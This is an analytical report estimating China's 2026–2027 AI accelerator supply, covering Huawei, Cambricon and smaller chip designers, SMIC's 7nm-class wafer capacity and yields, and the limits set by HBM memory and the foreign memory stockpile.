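Cambricon's plans assume that supply will grow enormously. Its performance target is revenue of at least 100 billion yuan over 2026 to 2028, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. If revenue is 13 billion yuan in 2026, it has to average more than 43 billion over the next two years, over three times as much. Cambricon could achieve some of that growth by selling more expensive chips, but it would surely need far more dies from SMIC, which also has to supply Huawei.

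It is also unclear how much of Cambricon's output the state carriers could get. ByteDance accounted for more than half of its orders at the time of the Bloomberg report, and Alibaba was expected to buy more.

### Hygon, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren

Hygon (海光信息) has higher revenue than Cambricon, but the two are hard to compare because Hygon sells general-purpose server processors as well as its DCU accelerators. 中国证券报 reported that Hygon's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 rose 58% to 14.96 billion yuan, including 5.86 billion in the third quarter. Without a separate figure for the DCU, this total is not enough to estimate how many accelerators Hygon shipped.

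MetaX (沐曦) is smaller and growing faster. It forecast revenue of 2.5 to 3.1 billion yuan for the same nine months, at least double the year before. 郑 calculates that about half or more of that came in the third quarter. If its accelerators sold for $10,000 each, MetaX would have sold roughly 38,000 to 46,000 in the nine months.

Moore Threads (摩尔线程), founded in 2020 by a former Nvidia vice-president, planned to begin mass production of its Huashan AI chip in 2026, according to Nikkei Asia's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer*. The company says Huashan performs close to the level of Nvidia's mainstay products. Even so, a chip in its first year of production is unlikely to add much to national supply.

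Biren (壁仞) had revenue of $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, up nearly 2,000% from a very low base a year earlier, according to Hart. If its accelerators sold for $10,000 each, Biren would have sold about 18,000, just over 2% of the 750,000 that Huawei would make in half a year at its 2026 rate.

It is less clear who manufactures the dies for these four companies than for Huawei and Cambricon. Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC was said to be making chips for other Chinese companies, but did not name them. If SMIC supplies these four, their growth adds less to the national total than it seems to, because each wafer used for MetaX or Biren is unavailable to Huawei or Cambricon. New designers increase the number of accelerators only if they bring in extra manufacturing capacity or get more working chips from each wafer.

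### Baidu's Kunlunxin and Alibaba's T-Head

Baidu and Alibaba, two of China's largest cloud companies, also have their own chip units. According to *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, Baidu's Kunlunxin (昆仑芯) makes the P800 and is developing a successor line, the M-series, while Alibaba's T-Head (平头哥) makes the Zhenwu. Kunlunxin plans to launch five AI chips by 2030. Both units' output is hard for outsiders to track because Baidu and Alibaba install the chips in their own data centers as well as selling them.

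These chips can help the national network even if no carrier buys one. Each accelerator that Baidu or Alibaba gets from its own unit is one fewer that it needs from Huawei, leaving more for the carriers. But this helps only if the dies come from a factory that is not already making Huawei's.

### How the totals compare with demand

Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators and Cambricon's 345,000, a generous estimate, would total about 1.85 million in 2026, not counting other suppliers. Estimated demand is about 1.2 million a year from the network alone, or 1.9 to 2.4 million with private companies included. On these figures, Chinese suppliers are already fairly close to meeting demand, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's account of the market.

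The assumed price may be the reason. The demand figures assume $20,000 per accelerator, while Huawei's reported revenue and shipments imply an average of $8,000. At $8,000, half of the network's budget, or $23.6 billion a year, would buy nearly 3 million Chinese accelerators a year, about twice what Huawei expects to ship in 2026. Huawei and Cambricon together would sell about $14 billion worth to all their customers. The carriers would then get at least as much computing power as the estimate in the previous section assumed, but they would struggle to spend the budget on schedule.

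The table gives the unit figures and their status. A dash means no figure is reliable enough to include. The revenue figures come from the companies, except Huawei's, which is a reported projection.

| Company | Units in 2025 | Units in 2026 | Latest revenue | Who makes the logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 800,000 (estimate, Epoch AI); 812,000 (other reports) | 1.5 million (estimate, Epoch AI; also the company's reported expectation) | $12 billion, full year 2026 | TSMC and SMIC; increasingly SMIC |
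| Cambricon | Under 167,000 (estimate, implied by the 2026 target) | 500,000 (target); up to 345,000 (estimate from revenue) | 9.53 billion yuan, first nine months of 2026 | SMIC |
| Hygon | – | – | 14.96 billion yuan, first nine months of 2026, including server processors | Unclear |
| MetaX | – | 38,000–46,000 in nine months (estimate at $10,000 each) | 2.5–3.1 billion yuan, first nine months of 2026 (company forecast) | Unclear |
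| Moore Threads | – | – | – | Unclear |
| Biren | – | 18,000 in six months (estimate at $10,000 each) | $183.9 million, first half of 2026 | Unclear |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | – | – | – | Unclear |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | – | – | – | Unclear |

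## Can Chinese factories make enough logic dies?

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for both the national network and private buyers if it sets aside a sizable share of its 7nm-class wafers for accelerators. At 20,000 wafers per month, a yield of about 18% would be enough to make 2.4 million accelerators a year, the high end of the demand range estimated earlier. But SMIC publishes neither its 7nm-class capacity nor its yield, and outside estimates of both vary widely.

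### How SMIC makes 7nm-class chips

The lithography machines that project a chip's design onto the wafer limit how fine the pattern can be. TSMC and Samsung use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for their densest chips. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength more than ten times as long. A single DUV exposure can print wires whose centres are about 80 nanometres apart. On SMIC's newest chips, the centres of the finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart.

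SMIC gets from one to the other by multiplying the lines after printing them:

1. A lithography machine prints a set of lines at a spacing it can manage.
2. Another machine coats the lines with a thin film, and an etching step strips most of it away, leaving a thin wall on each side of every line.
3. A further etch removes the original lines. Two walls now stand where there was one line, so the spacing has halved.
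4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 on the new walls halves the spacing again.

Engineers call the first three steps double patterning and all four quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Their measurements, published in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, point to quadruple patterning in the finest wiring layer and double patterning in the next two. SMIC also needs extra exposures to cut the lines where a wire has to end, which is why people often describe the method as exposing each layer several times.

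The extra steps send each wafer through the coating, etching and lithography machines more often, so the same factory finishes fewer wafers per month. Epoch AI expects throughput to fall further, and costs to rise, if SMIC uses DUV to make even finer patterns.

They also reduce the yield, because each pattern has to line up with the ones beneath it to within a few nanometres. A wire that lands slightly off can touch its neighbour or miss its contact. Wccftech's *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography* explains that errors in the position of edges become more serious as patterning gets more aggressive. If each of ten extra steps ruined 1% of the dies, the factory would lose almost 10% of its output.

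A comparison with TSMC's N6 process shows how much of this work comes from the lack of EUV. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre on the Kirin 9030, slightly more than the 107.7 million on a phone chip made with N6, which uses no quadruple patterning in its wiring.

### N+2 or N+3?

In June 2026, Tom's Hardware described N+2 as SMIC's most advanced stable process. Epoch AI says the newer N+3 is already in mass production and that SMIC uses it for the Ascend 950. Teardowns of the Kirin 9030 confirm that N+3 is in mass production, but not that the Ascend 950 uses it.

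TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in December 2025 from measurements of a chip in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Ahmad and Wagner reached the same conclusion four days after the Tom's Hardware article on the plan, and Tom's Hardware covered their findings in *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*. N+3 is still a 7nm-class process, and TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* places it well short of the 5nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell. But SMIC uses it to make a flagship phone's chip, so N+3 is in commercial production and N+2 is no longer SMIC's most advanced process.

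N+3 may not be "stable" enough for accelerators, whose dies are roughly three to five times larger than the Kirin 9030's (about 140 mm²) and therefore much more likely to contain a defect. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued that N+3 would not be viable for data center chips because yields on such large dies would be too low. But in May, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggested that smaller dies joined by advanced packaging could bring reasonable yields and large volumes.

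Huawei had already shrunk its logic dies. The 910C has two of about 665 mm² each, and the 950 has two of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this to improve the yield at SMIC.

Neither lab took apart an Ascend 950, so the claim that SMIC makes it on N+3 depends on Epoch AI's account. If that account is right, SMIC has been producing accelerator dies on N+3 since at least the first quarter of 2026, when the 950PR was in mass production. TechInsights' March assessment would then be too pessimistic about what SMIC can make, though perhaps not about the yield. Huawei has few alternatives to SMIC, so it may be willing to pay for a lot of wasted silicon.

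### What the 93% measures

The utilization rate of above 93% that Tom's Hardware gave for N+2 appears to be the rate for SMIC as a whole, not for that process. TrendForce reported a company-wide rate of 93.1% for the first quarter of 2026, the latest rate available at the time.

In its second-quarter results, SMIC (2026) defines the utilization rate as total wafers produced divided by estimated total capacity. The rate covers every factory the company runs, including those that make simple power and display chips on old processes. The results break down revenue by region, application and wafer size, but not by process generation, and they give no separate utilization rate for the 7nm-class lines. The confusion continued after the June article. In August, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) gave the second-quarter rate of 93.7% as that of "China's only 7nm-class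 foundry", which is accurate, but readers could mistake it for the rate of the 7nm-class lines alone.

SMIC's latest utilization rate is higher, at 97.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 95.8% a year earlier, according to 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*. Its capacity was equivalent to 1,116,800 eight-inch wafers per month, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). SMIC makes its advanced chips on 12-inch wafers, the size used for accelerators. These have 2.25 times the area, so its capacity is equivalent to about 496,000 of them per month.

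These totals give a range for how full the 7nm-class lines were, if those lines account for 60,000 of SMIC's 12-inch wafers per month, which is one forecast for 2026. In the first quarter, SMIC had about 33,000 wafers per month of unused capacity. The 7nm-class lines were 45% full if they had all of it and completely full if they had none, so the 93.1% is compatible with anything in that range. By the third quarter, unused capacity had fallen to about 13,000 wafers per month, which raises the minimum to 78%.

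The lines for advanced chips are probably close to full, given how many designers want them, but SMIC's company-wide utilization rate is poor evidence of this because it also covers older lines. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that SMIC beat its own revenue forecast in the third quarter because demand for AI-related chips grew faster than expected, and that its co-chief executive cited power-management (BCD) chips, specialty memory and controllers as examples. These chips go into the equipment around accelerators, and foundries generally make them on much older processes.

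A foundry with a high utilization rate can still raise output, but only by adding machines, improving yields or changing its mix of products.

### How many 7nm-class wafers can SMIC make?

Three widely cited estimates differ so much partly because they count different things.

| Forecaster | Wafers per month | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, SemiAnalysis | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | All of SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below, including phone chips |
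| Morgan Stanley | 20,000 in 2027; 42,000 in 2028 | Probably only wafers for AI chips |
| Goldman Sachs | 30,000 to 50,000 added each year | New advanced capacity, probably at more than one company |

The first row comes from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), who called their figures conservative. They expected accelerators to use only some of these wafers. In their baseline, Ascend dies required at most 20,000 wafers per month.

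Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 is 20,000 wafers per month, a quarter of SemiAnalysis's 80,000. If it covered everything SMIC makes on these processes, it would be less than half of the capacity SemiAnalysis thought SMIC already had at the end of 2025, and Huawei's phones would take a large part of it. The figure makes more sense as the number of wafers used for AI chips, which would make the two forecasts compatible.

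Goldman Sachs's figures are harder to reconcile with either. Adding 30,000 to 50,000 a year to the 45,000 at the end of 2025 would bring the total to between 105,000 and 145,000 by the end of 2027, well above SemiAnalysis's 80,000.

SMIC's reported capacity provides a rough check on these growth rates. It rose from 1,058,750 eight-inch equivalents per month in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 1,116,800 three quarters later, or about 26,000 more 12-inch wafers per month. AnySilicon reports that management put the second-quarter addition at about 8,000 12-inch wafers, in line with that pace. At this rate, SMIC would add monthly capacity of about 34,000 12-inch wafers over a full year, and that capacity would cover chips of every kind.

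SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 requires 15,000 of those to be 7nm-class, or a little under half. That is a large share for a company that has also grown this year by making much simpler chips, but it is possible. The low end of Goldman's range would use up nearly all of the additions, and the high end would exceed them. Goldman must be counting factories outside SMIC, or expecting SMIC to build much faster than it did in 2026.

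### From wafers to accelerators

To turn wafers into accelerators, one needs the yield, which depends strongly on the size of the die. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of dies with no defect is

yield = e^(−*D* × *A*)

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* is the average number of defects per unit of area. The yield falls exponentially as the die gets larger, since doubling the area squares the yield: a 70% chance of having no defect becomes 49%.

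Epoch AI uses the Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 mm², to illustrate how yield falls as dies get larger. If 70% of these chips work, there are about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that defect rate, 12% of 800 mm² dies would work. For Huawei's accelerators, the yield would be about 35% for a 400 mm² die and 18% for a 665 mm² one.

A 12-inch wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm² or about 80 of 665 mm², allowing for waste at the round edge. The table is based on 20,000 wafers per month for a full year.

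| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each logic die | 400 mm² | 665 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Yield | 35% | 18% |
| Working dies per wafer | 50 | 14 |
| Working dies per year | 12 million | 3.4 million |
| Accelerators per year, at two dies each | 6 million | 1.7 million |

Using smaller dies lets Huawei build about three and a half times as many accelerators from the same wafers. Half of the improvement comes from fitting more dies on each wafer and half from better yield. These totals don't subtract packages that fail during assembly. Epoch AI assumes elsewhere that 80% of packages succeed, which would reduce the 6 million to 4.8 million.

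The result is very sensitive to the yield, and 35% may be too high. That figure is based on a 70% yield for the Kirin 9020, which Epoch AI assumed rather than measured. SMIC makes the Kirin 9020 on N+2, while the Ascend 950 apparently uses N+3, a newer process with more patterning steps. If only half of the phone chips made on N+3 worked, the same formula would give a 14% yield for the Ascend 950's dies, and 20,000 wafers per month would provide enough dies for 2.4 million accelerators a year instead of 6 million.

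However, the formula tends to underestimate the yield of large dies. Real defects often cluster, so several land on one die and leave its neighbours intact. An accelerator also contains many copies of the same computing core, so a designer can switch off a faulty one and sell the chip as a slightly slower model.

Goldman Sachs puts the yield at 23% in 2026, rising to 50% by 2030. These figures are hard to interpret without a die size. A 23% yield would be better than Epoch AI's illustration if the die is 665 mm², but considerably worse if it is 400 mm². Bloomberg reported a yield of about 20% for Cambricon's largest die. Epoch AI's defect rate would give that yield on a die of about 620 mm², a plausible size for a large accelerator. This lends some support to the illustration, though Cambricon's die may be smaller.

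The next table shows how many million Ascend 950s SMIC's wafers could supply each year at different yields, before packaging losses. The 10% column reflects the kind of yield TechInsights feared.

| Wafers per month for accelerators | 10% yield | 23% yield | 35% yield | 50% yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
| 20,000 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
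| 42,000 | 3.6 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 18.0 |

Meeting demand of 2.4 million accelerators a year would take 3 million sets of dies if a fifth of packages fail. SMIC would need about 10,000 wafers per month to make them at a 35% yield, or 15,000 at 23%. If accelerators cost only $8,000 and the network alone bought nearly 3 million a year, SMIC would need between 12,000 and 19,000 wafers per month at those yields. Morgan Stanley's figure of 20,000 for 2027 would be enough in all of these cases, but at a 10% yield it would not meet either level of demand.

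The table also makes it doubtful that a shortage of logic dies is limiting Huawei now. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. Including packaging losses, their dies take only 4,400 wafers per month at a 35% yield, or 6,800 at 23%. That is about a tenth of SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's 7nm-class capacity. If SMIC were giving Huawei 20,000 wafers per month for the 950, logic dies would limit production to 1.07 million only if the yield were below 8%. More likely, Huawei is ordering fewer wafers because it lacks another part.

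Patel and colleagues argued in September 2025 that memory would soon replace SMIC as the bottleneck. They estimated that China's advanced factories could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. At an 18% yield, that would take all 60,000 of the 7nm-class wafers SMIC makes a month. If accelerators got only 20,000 of those wafers, the yield would have to be 52%, on a very large die. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers per month could produce millions of Ascend dies per month, but they must have meant "per year", since that many wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of this size even if every one works. Their figures look optimistic, but their general conclusion would hold even with much lower ones, especially now that Huawei has moved to smaller dies.

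### Why use the newer process at all?

If N+3 has more defects than N+2, its higher density still makes up for a good deal of the output Huawei would lose by switching to it. Ahmad and Wagner found that the basic logic cells are 9.5% shorter on N+3 and the transistor gates 9.5% closer together. The same circuit therefore takes about 18% less area, so a 400 mm² die on N+3 would need about 490 mm² on N+2.

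At Epoch AI's defect rate, a wafer of the larger N+2 dies would yield about 32 working dies, compared with 50 for the smaller N+3 dies. N+3 would still yield more working dies per wafer if its defect rate were less than about 1.4 times that of N+2. This comparison favors N+3 because it leaves out the longer time its wafers take to process, but it shows why Huawei might accept a less mature process.

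Ahmad and Wagner estimate that the next process, N+4, could raise density by about a fifth, to the level of TSMC's 5nm process. At least one more wiring layer would need quadruple patterning, and they expect the move from N+3 to N+4 to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will probably use N+4 for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Any early yield problems would then come just as the government wants the network linked up.

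### The dies from TSMC

For the past two years, SMIC has not had to supply all of Huawei's dies. In 2024, Huawei got around US export controls by buying roughly $500 million worth of 7nm wafers from TSMC through an intermediary, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, which can be used in both the 910C and the older 910B. At an 18% yield, SMIC would need about 200,000 wafers to make that many, or 17,000 per month for a year.

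Huawei has probably used most of this stock. SemiAnalysis estimates that it shipped 507,000 accelerators in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which use one die each. It estimates that Huawei shipped another 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which use two. Together these accelerators used about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed. The higher figure would leave about 400,000 of the TSMC dies at the start of 2026, plus one more for every die that SMIC supplied over those two years.

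Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would take about 1.1 million dies, including those lost in packaging. SMIC must therefore have made a substantial number of the 910C's dies as well. SemiAnalysis expected the stock of TSMC-made dies to run out by about June 2026.

Replacing the lost stockpile in 2027 would take only a small share of SMIC's capacity under any of the forecasts. To replace 430,000 910Cs with the same number of 950s, SMIC would need 1,800 more wafers per month at a 35% yield, or 2,700 at a 23% yield.

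### Who else wants SMIC's wafers

Huawei's accelerators compete with other products for 7nm-class wafers. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) argue that this capacity is a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. The arithmetic above suggests that total capacity is ample, but individual designers can still face a shortage. For example, SMIC might have enough wafers for 2 million accelerators and still turn away a small company because it has promised them to Huawei and Cambricon.

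Phone processors are probably the biggest competing use. A wafer holds nearly 450 chips of the Kirin 9030's size. At a 70% yield, SMIC gets about 310 working phone chips from a wafer that could instead supply enough dies for 25 Ascend 950s. Making 10 million phone chips a year takes about 2,650 wafers per month. Epoch AI says that Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions. If 40 million of them a year used these processors, they would take around 10,600 wafers per month, well above the estimate for the Ascend 950 in 2026.

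Making fewer phone chips could also be the fastest way to free up wafers for accelerators. Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC gave accelerators a low share of its capacity because phone chips made better business sense, and that this could change quickly. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can still have TSMC make their processors, so a cut in Huawei's phone production would not leave the country short of phones. Huawei would, however, give up sales in one of its main businesses.

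SMIC's results contain faint signs of such a shift. Smartphones brought in 14.3% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21.5% a year earlier, according to 凤凰网. Since total revenue grew by a third, revenue from phone chips fell by only about a tenth. Many of those chips are cheap parts made on older processes, and weak phone sales would have the same effect, so the figures don't show that SMIC has moved 7nm-class wafers from phones to accelerators.

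### Factories outside SMIC

Two groups of factories could add to SMIC's output. The first belongs to Hua Hong, a rival foundry group. According to Ahmad and Wagner, SMIC is licensing both N+2 and N+3 to HLMC, part of Hua Hong, on the government's orders. A licence saves the new factory years of development, but the factory still needs machines, trained engineers and time to reduce its defect rate. Its yields on large dies will probably be lower than SMIC's at first.

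The second group is factories linked to Huawei. SemiAnalysis calculates that Huawei's network was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up 27% from 2023 and from almost nothing in 2022. For comparison, SMIC's capital spending was $3.4 billion in the first half of 2026, an annual rate of nearly $7 billion. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that SemiAnalysis says Huawei created, had also raised $2.8 billion, some of it for factories that would serve only Huawei.

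In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reporting that these factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's by 2026. There is little sign that this has happened, at least for 7nm-class chips. In August 2026, James still described SMIC as China's only foundry of that class, and Epoch AI lists SMIC as the manufacturer of every Ascend generation through 2028. Xu's wish for Huawei's suppliers to expand faster also suggests that Huawei still depends on them.

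The spending is too large to dismiss, though, and a new chip factory often takes several years to reach full output. If the equipment bought in 2024 makes 7nm-class wafers in 2027 or 2028, it could free SMIC's lines for Cambricon and the smaller designers. Forecasts based on SMIC alone would then be too low.

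## Is there enough memory, and can it be packaged?

Huawei probably has enough memory for about 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, but only because half of them use a slower kind and a third use foreign memory that is running out. For Huawei to make as many in 2027 without foreign memory, Chinese factories would have to supply it with about three times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as in 2026. They could do that if production expands as planned, but the expansion was already behind schedule in the autumn. Packaging looks like a smaller problem for now.

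### Why HBM is hard to make

The dies stacked in HBM are DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Stacking them adds several steps to the usual process:

1. The memory factory etches deep holes through each die and fills them with copper, so that signals can travel up and down the stack.
2. Grinding machines thin the wafers to tens of microns, thinner than most human hairs.
3. Testers sort the dies and discard the faulty ones.
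4. A packaging line bonds eight or twelve good dies on top of one another. Thin dies warp and crack under heat, and one bad joint can ruin the stack.
5. The finished stack goes through another round of tests before it joins a logic die in an accelerator.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, loses potential HBM output in both die testing and stack assembly. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate that 35% of its dies for eight-layer HBM pass the first tests and that 70% of the stacks survive assembly. At those rates, only about a quarter of the potential output is usable. If each layer is equally risky to add, a 70% success rate over eight layers means about 96% per layer, and only about 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive assembly.

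The first round of tests is essential at such yields. If 35% of the dies worked and the packaging line put them in stacks of eight without testing them, only about one stack in 4,400 would have eight good dies.

A shortage of HBM leaves working logic dies unused. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had enough logic dies to ship 1.175 million accelerators in 2025 but enough memory for only 805,000. On those figures, dies for 370,000 accelerators went unused that year. Huawei can still use them if it finds memory later, but until then extra wafers from SMIC would only add to the surplus.

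### CXMT and the smaller makers

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), based in Hefei, had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest supplier, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Wang and colleagues expect its capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers per month by the end of the year, not far behind the American company Micron.

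Hardly any of that capacity makes HBM. About 99% of CXMT's 2025 revenue came from ordinary DRAM for computers, servers and phones, and Wang and colleagues think only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers per month went to HBM at the end of that year. The prospectus for CXMT's share listing does not mention HBM. CXMT has good commercial reasons to favor ordinary DRAM, since a wafer of it holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and a worldwide memory shortage has made it extremely profitable. CXMT's operating margin was about 70% in the first quarter of 2026.

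CXMT's HBM is also behind schedule. HBM generations run from HBM2E through HBM3 and HBM3E to HBM4, which Samsung now sells. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that technical barriers and requirements to use local suppliers were delaying mass production of CXMT's HBM3. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* gave the second half of 2026 as the new date. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT might skip HBM3 for HBM3E because customers wanted a more competitive product for 2027.

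CXMT seems to have done roughly that. At the end of August, The Information reported that CXMT was making HBM3E in small quantities, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports* (2026). In late October, two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers, and one of them expected limited production to begin within two months. Both sources put the yield at 20% to 30%, against about 70% at the South Korean market leader, SK Hynix. One said that in tests the memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E.

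A yield of 20% to 30% for HBM3E is a little better than Wang and colleagues expected. They modelled about 25% for HBM3, which is easier to make, and thought the yield for HBM3E would be lower. But no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume as of 25 November, according to *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026).

The only other Chinese supplier in Epoch AI's estimates is XMC, a chipmaker in Wuhan. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. XMC and its affiliate YMTC have a combined DRAM capacity of about 50,000 wafers per month, according to a forecast by the research firm Citrini that Tom's Hardware reported, so even converting all of it to HBM would not make up for a failure at CXMT. A third company, JHICC, makes HBM2E, the type in much of Huawei's foreign stockpile. JHICC could in principle keep some 910C production going,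 but TrendForce described its output as limited and mainly for testing and niche uses.

The shortage is already raising prices. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50% in September as memory costs rose. If the $20,000 accelerator price assumed earlier rose by the same percentage, the network's $118 billion would buy between 3.9 million and 4.9 million Chinese accelerators instead of 5.9 million. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, links Cambricon's disappointing third-quarter sales to tighter chip supply, which would fit with the company's large inventory.

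### Where Huawei's memory comes from in 2026

Epoch AI built its estimate of 1.5 million Huawei accelerators by adding up the memory Huawei could get from each source.

| Accelerator | Memory | Units in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory similar to LPDDR, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 50% |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, from the 2024 stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 29% |
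| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 16% |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 5% |

About a third of the accelerators (34%) therefore depend on foreign memory, and only 16% use Chinese HBM. If officials counted an accelerator as domestic only when its memory was Chinese, 66% of Huawei's output would qualify, which is below the 80% target.

The Chinese HBM figure may also be too high for 2026. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the accelerator, so the HBM in those 240,000 chips would have to come from wafers that CXMT and XMC started by about July. In June, Wang and colleagues wrote that CXMT was still struggling to stabilise its supply. Huawei doesn't expect to ship the 950DT in volume until the end of 2026 or early 2027, so many of these chips will probably count toward 2027 supply.

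### The foreign stockpile

The US announced controls on HBM exports to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. Suppliers used the time before the deadline to keep shipping. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, out of about 13 million that Chinese companies collected in total.

Epoch AI works out how much of this was left for 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes each. It subtracts about 122 million gigabytes for the memory in accelerators Huawei had already built and the memory lost in failed packages. The remaining 45 million gigabytes are enough for 280,000 910Cs.

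This is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumptions. The remainder would cover only 150,000 accelerators if Huawei had received 70% of the stacks, and 410,000 if it had received 90%.

The smuggling estimate is even less certain, and Epoch AI calls it "highly speculative". It starts from the published monthly revenue of two distributors of Samsung products that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI treats their revenue above a normal baseline as sales of smuggled memory, converts it to gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assigns 80% of that memory to Huawei. This adds 150,000 accelerators made with memory smuggled in 2025 and 80,000 made with memory smuggled in 2026.

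All three assumptions could be wrong. Some of the extra revenue may not have come from HBM, and smugglers may have used other companies that don't publish their sales. The price may also have been higher, since Reuters' sources said that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times more than usual. At $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, enough for about 77,000 extra Huawei accelerators rather than 230,000.

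The evidence that smuggling continues is stronger than the evidence of its scale. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought the route through the two distributors had closed because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal, but they did not rule out other routes. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that some Chinese companies were still obtaining HBM3. According to their industry contacts, some of it passes through foreign offices or partner companies in third countries, and some arrives inside partly assembled modules, from which Chinese companies recover the memory.

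This uncertainty has a limited effect on the 2026 total, though. Even if no smuggled memory had reached Huawei in either year, Epoch AI's method would still give about 1.27 million accelerators. The end of the stockpile matters more, because Huawei cannot legally replace that memory.

### Why output did not fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that a lack of memory would limit Huawei to about 300,000 accelerators in 2026, rather than 805,000. They expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Huawei will make five times as many accelerators as they predicted, or about four times as many if all of the 950DTs slip into 2027.

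The two estimates of Chinese HBM are close. Epoch AI's 240,000 950DTs would need about 29 million gigabytes, including packaging losses, and 2 million stacks of 16 gigabytes would hold 32 million gigabytes. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis's later estimates of CXMT's wafers.

The prediction was wrong about the other sources. The foreign stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and Huawei found a way to sell accelerators without HBM. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory such as LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale. Huawei got around part of the problem by designing the 950PR for prefill, the stage in which a model processes the user's input. Prefill requires many calculations for each byte of data the chip fetches, so slow memory hinders it less than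 it hinders generating the answer.

The 950PR accounts for all of Huawei's growth in 2026. Without it, Epoch AI's estimate would be 750,000 accelerators, slightly fewer than in 2025. Patel and colleagues therefore correctly predicted that HBM would limit production, but they wrongly assumed that every accelerator needed it.

Huawei's Xu said in 2025 that all the coming Ascend chips would use HBM designed by Huawei, Fortune reported. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) described this HBM as a key feature of the 950. Downing notes that Huawei ships the memory without naming its source. Epoch AI, however, thinks the 950PR uses something closer to LPDDR, because its bandwidth is only 1.6 terabytes per second, half that of the 910C, and because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the logic dies for HBM. It does not rule out a custom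 CXMT design somewhere between LPDDR and HBM.

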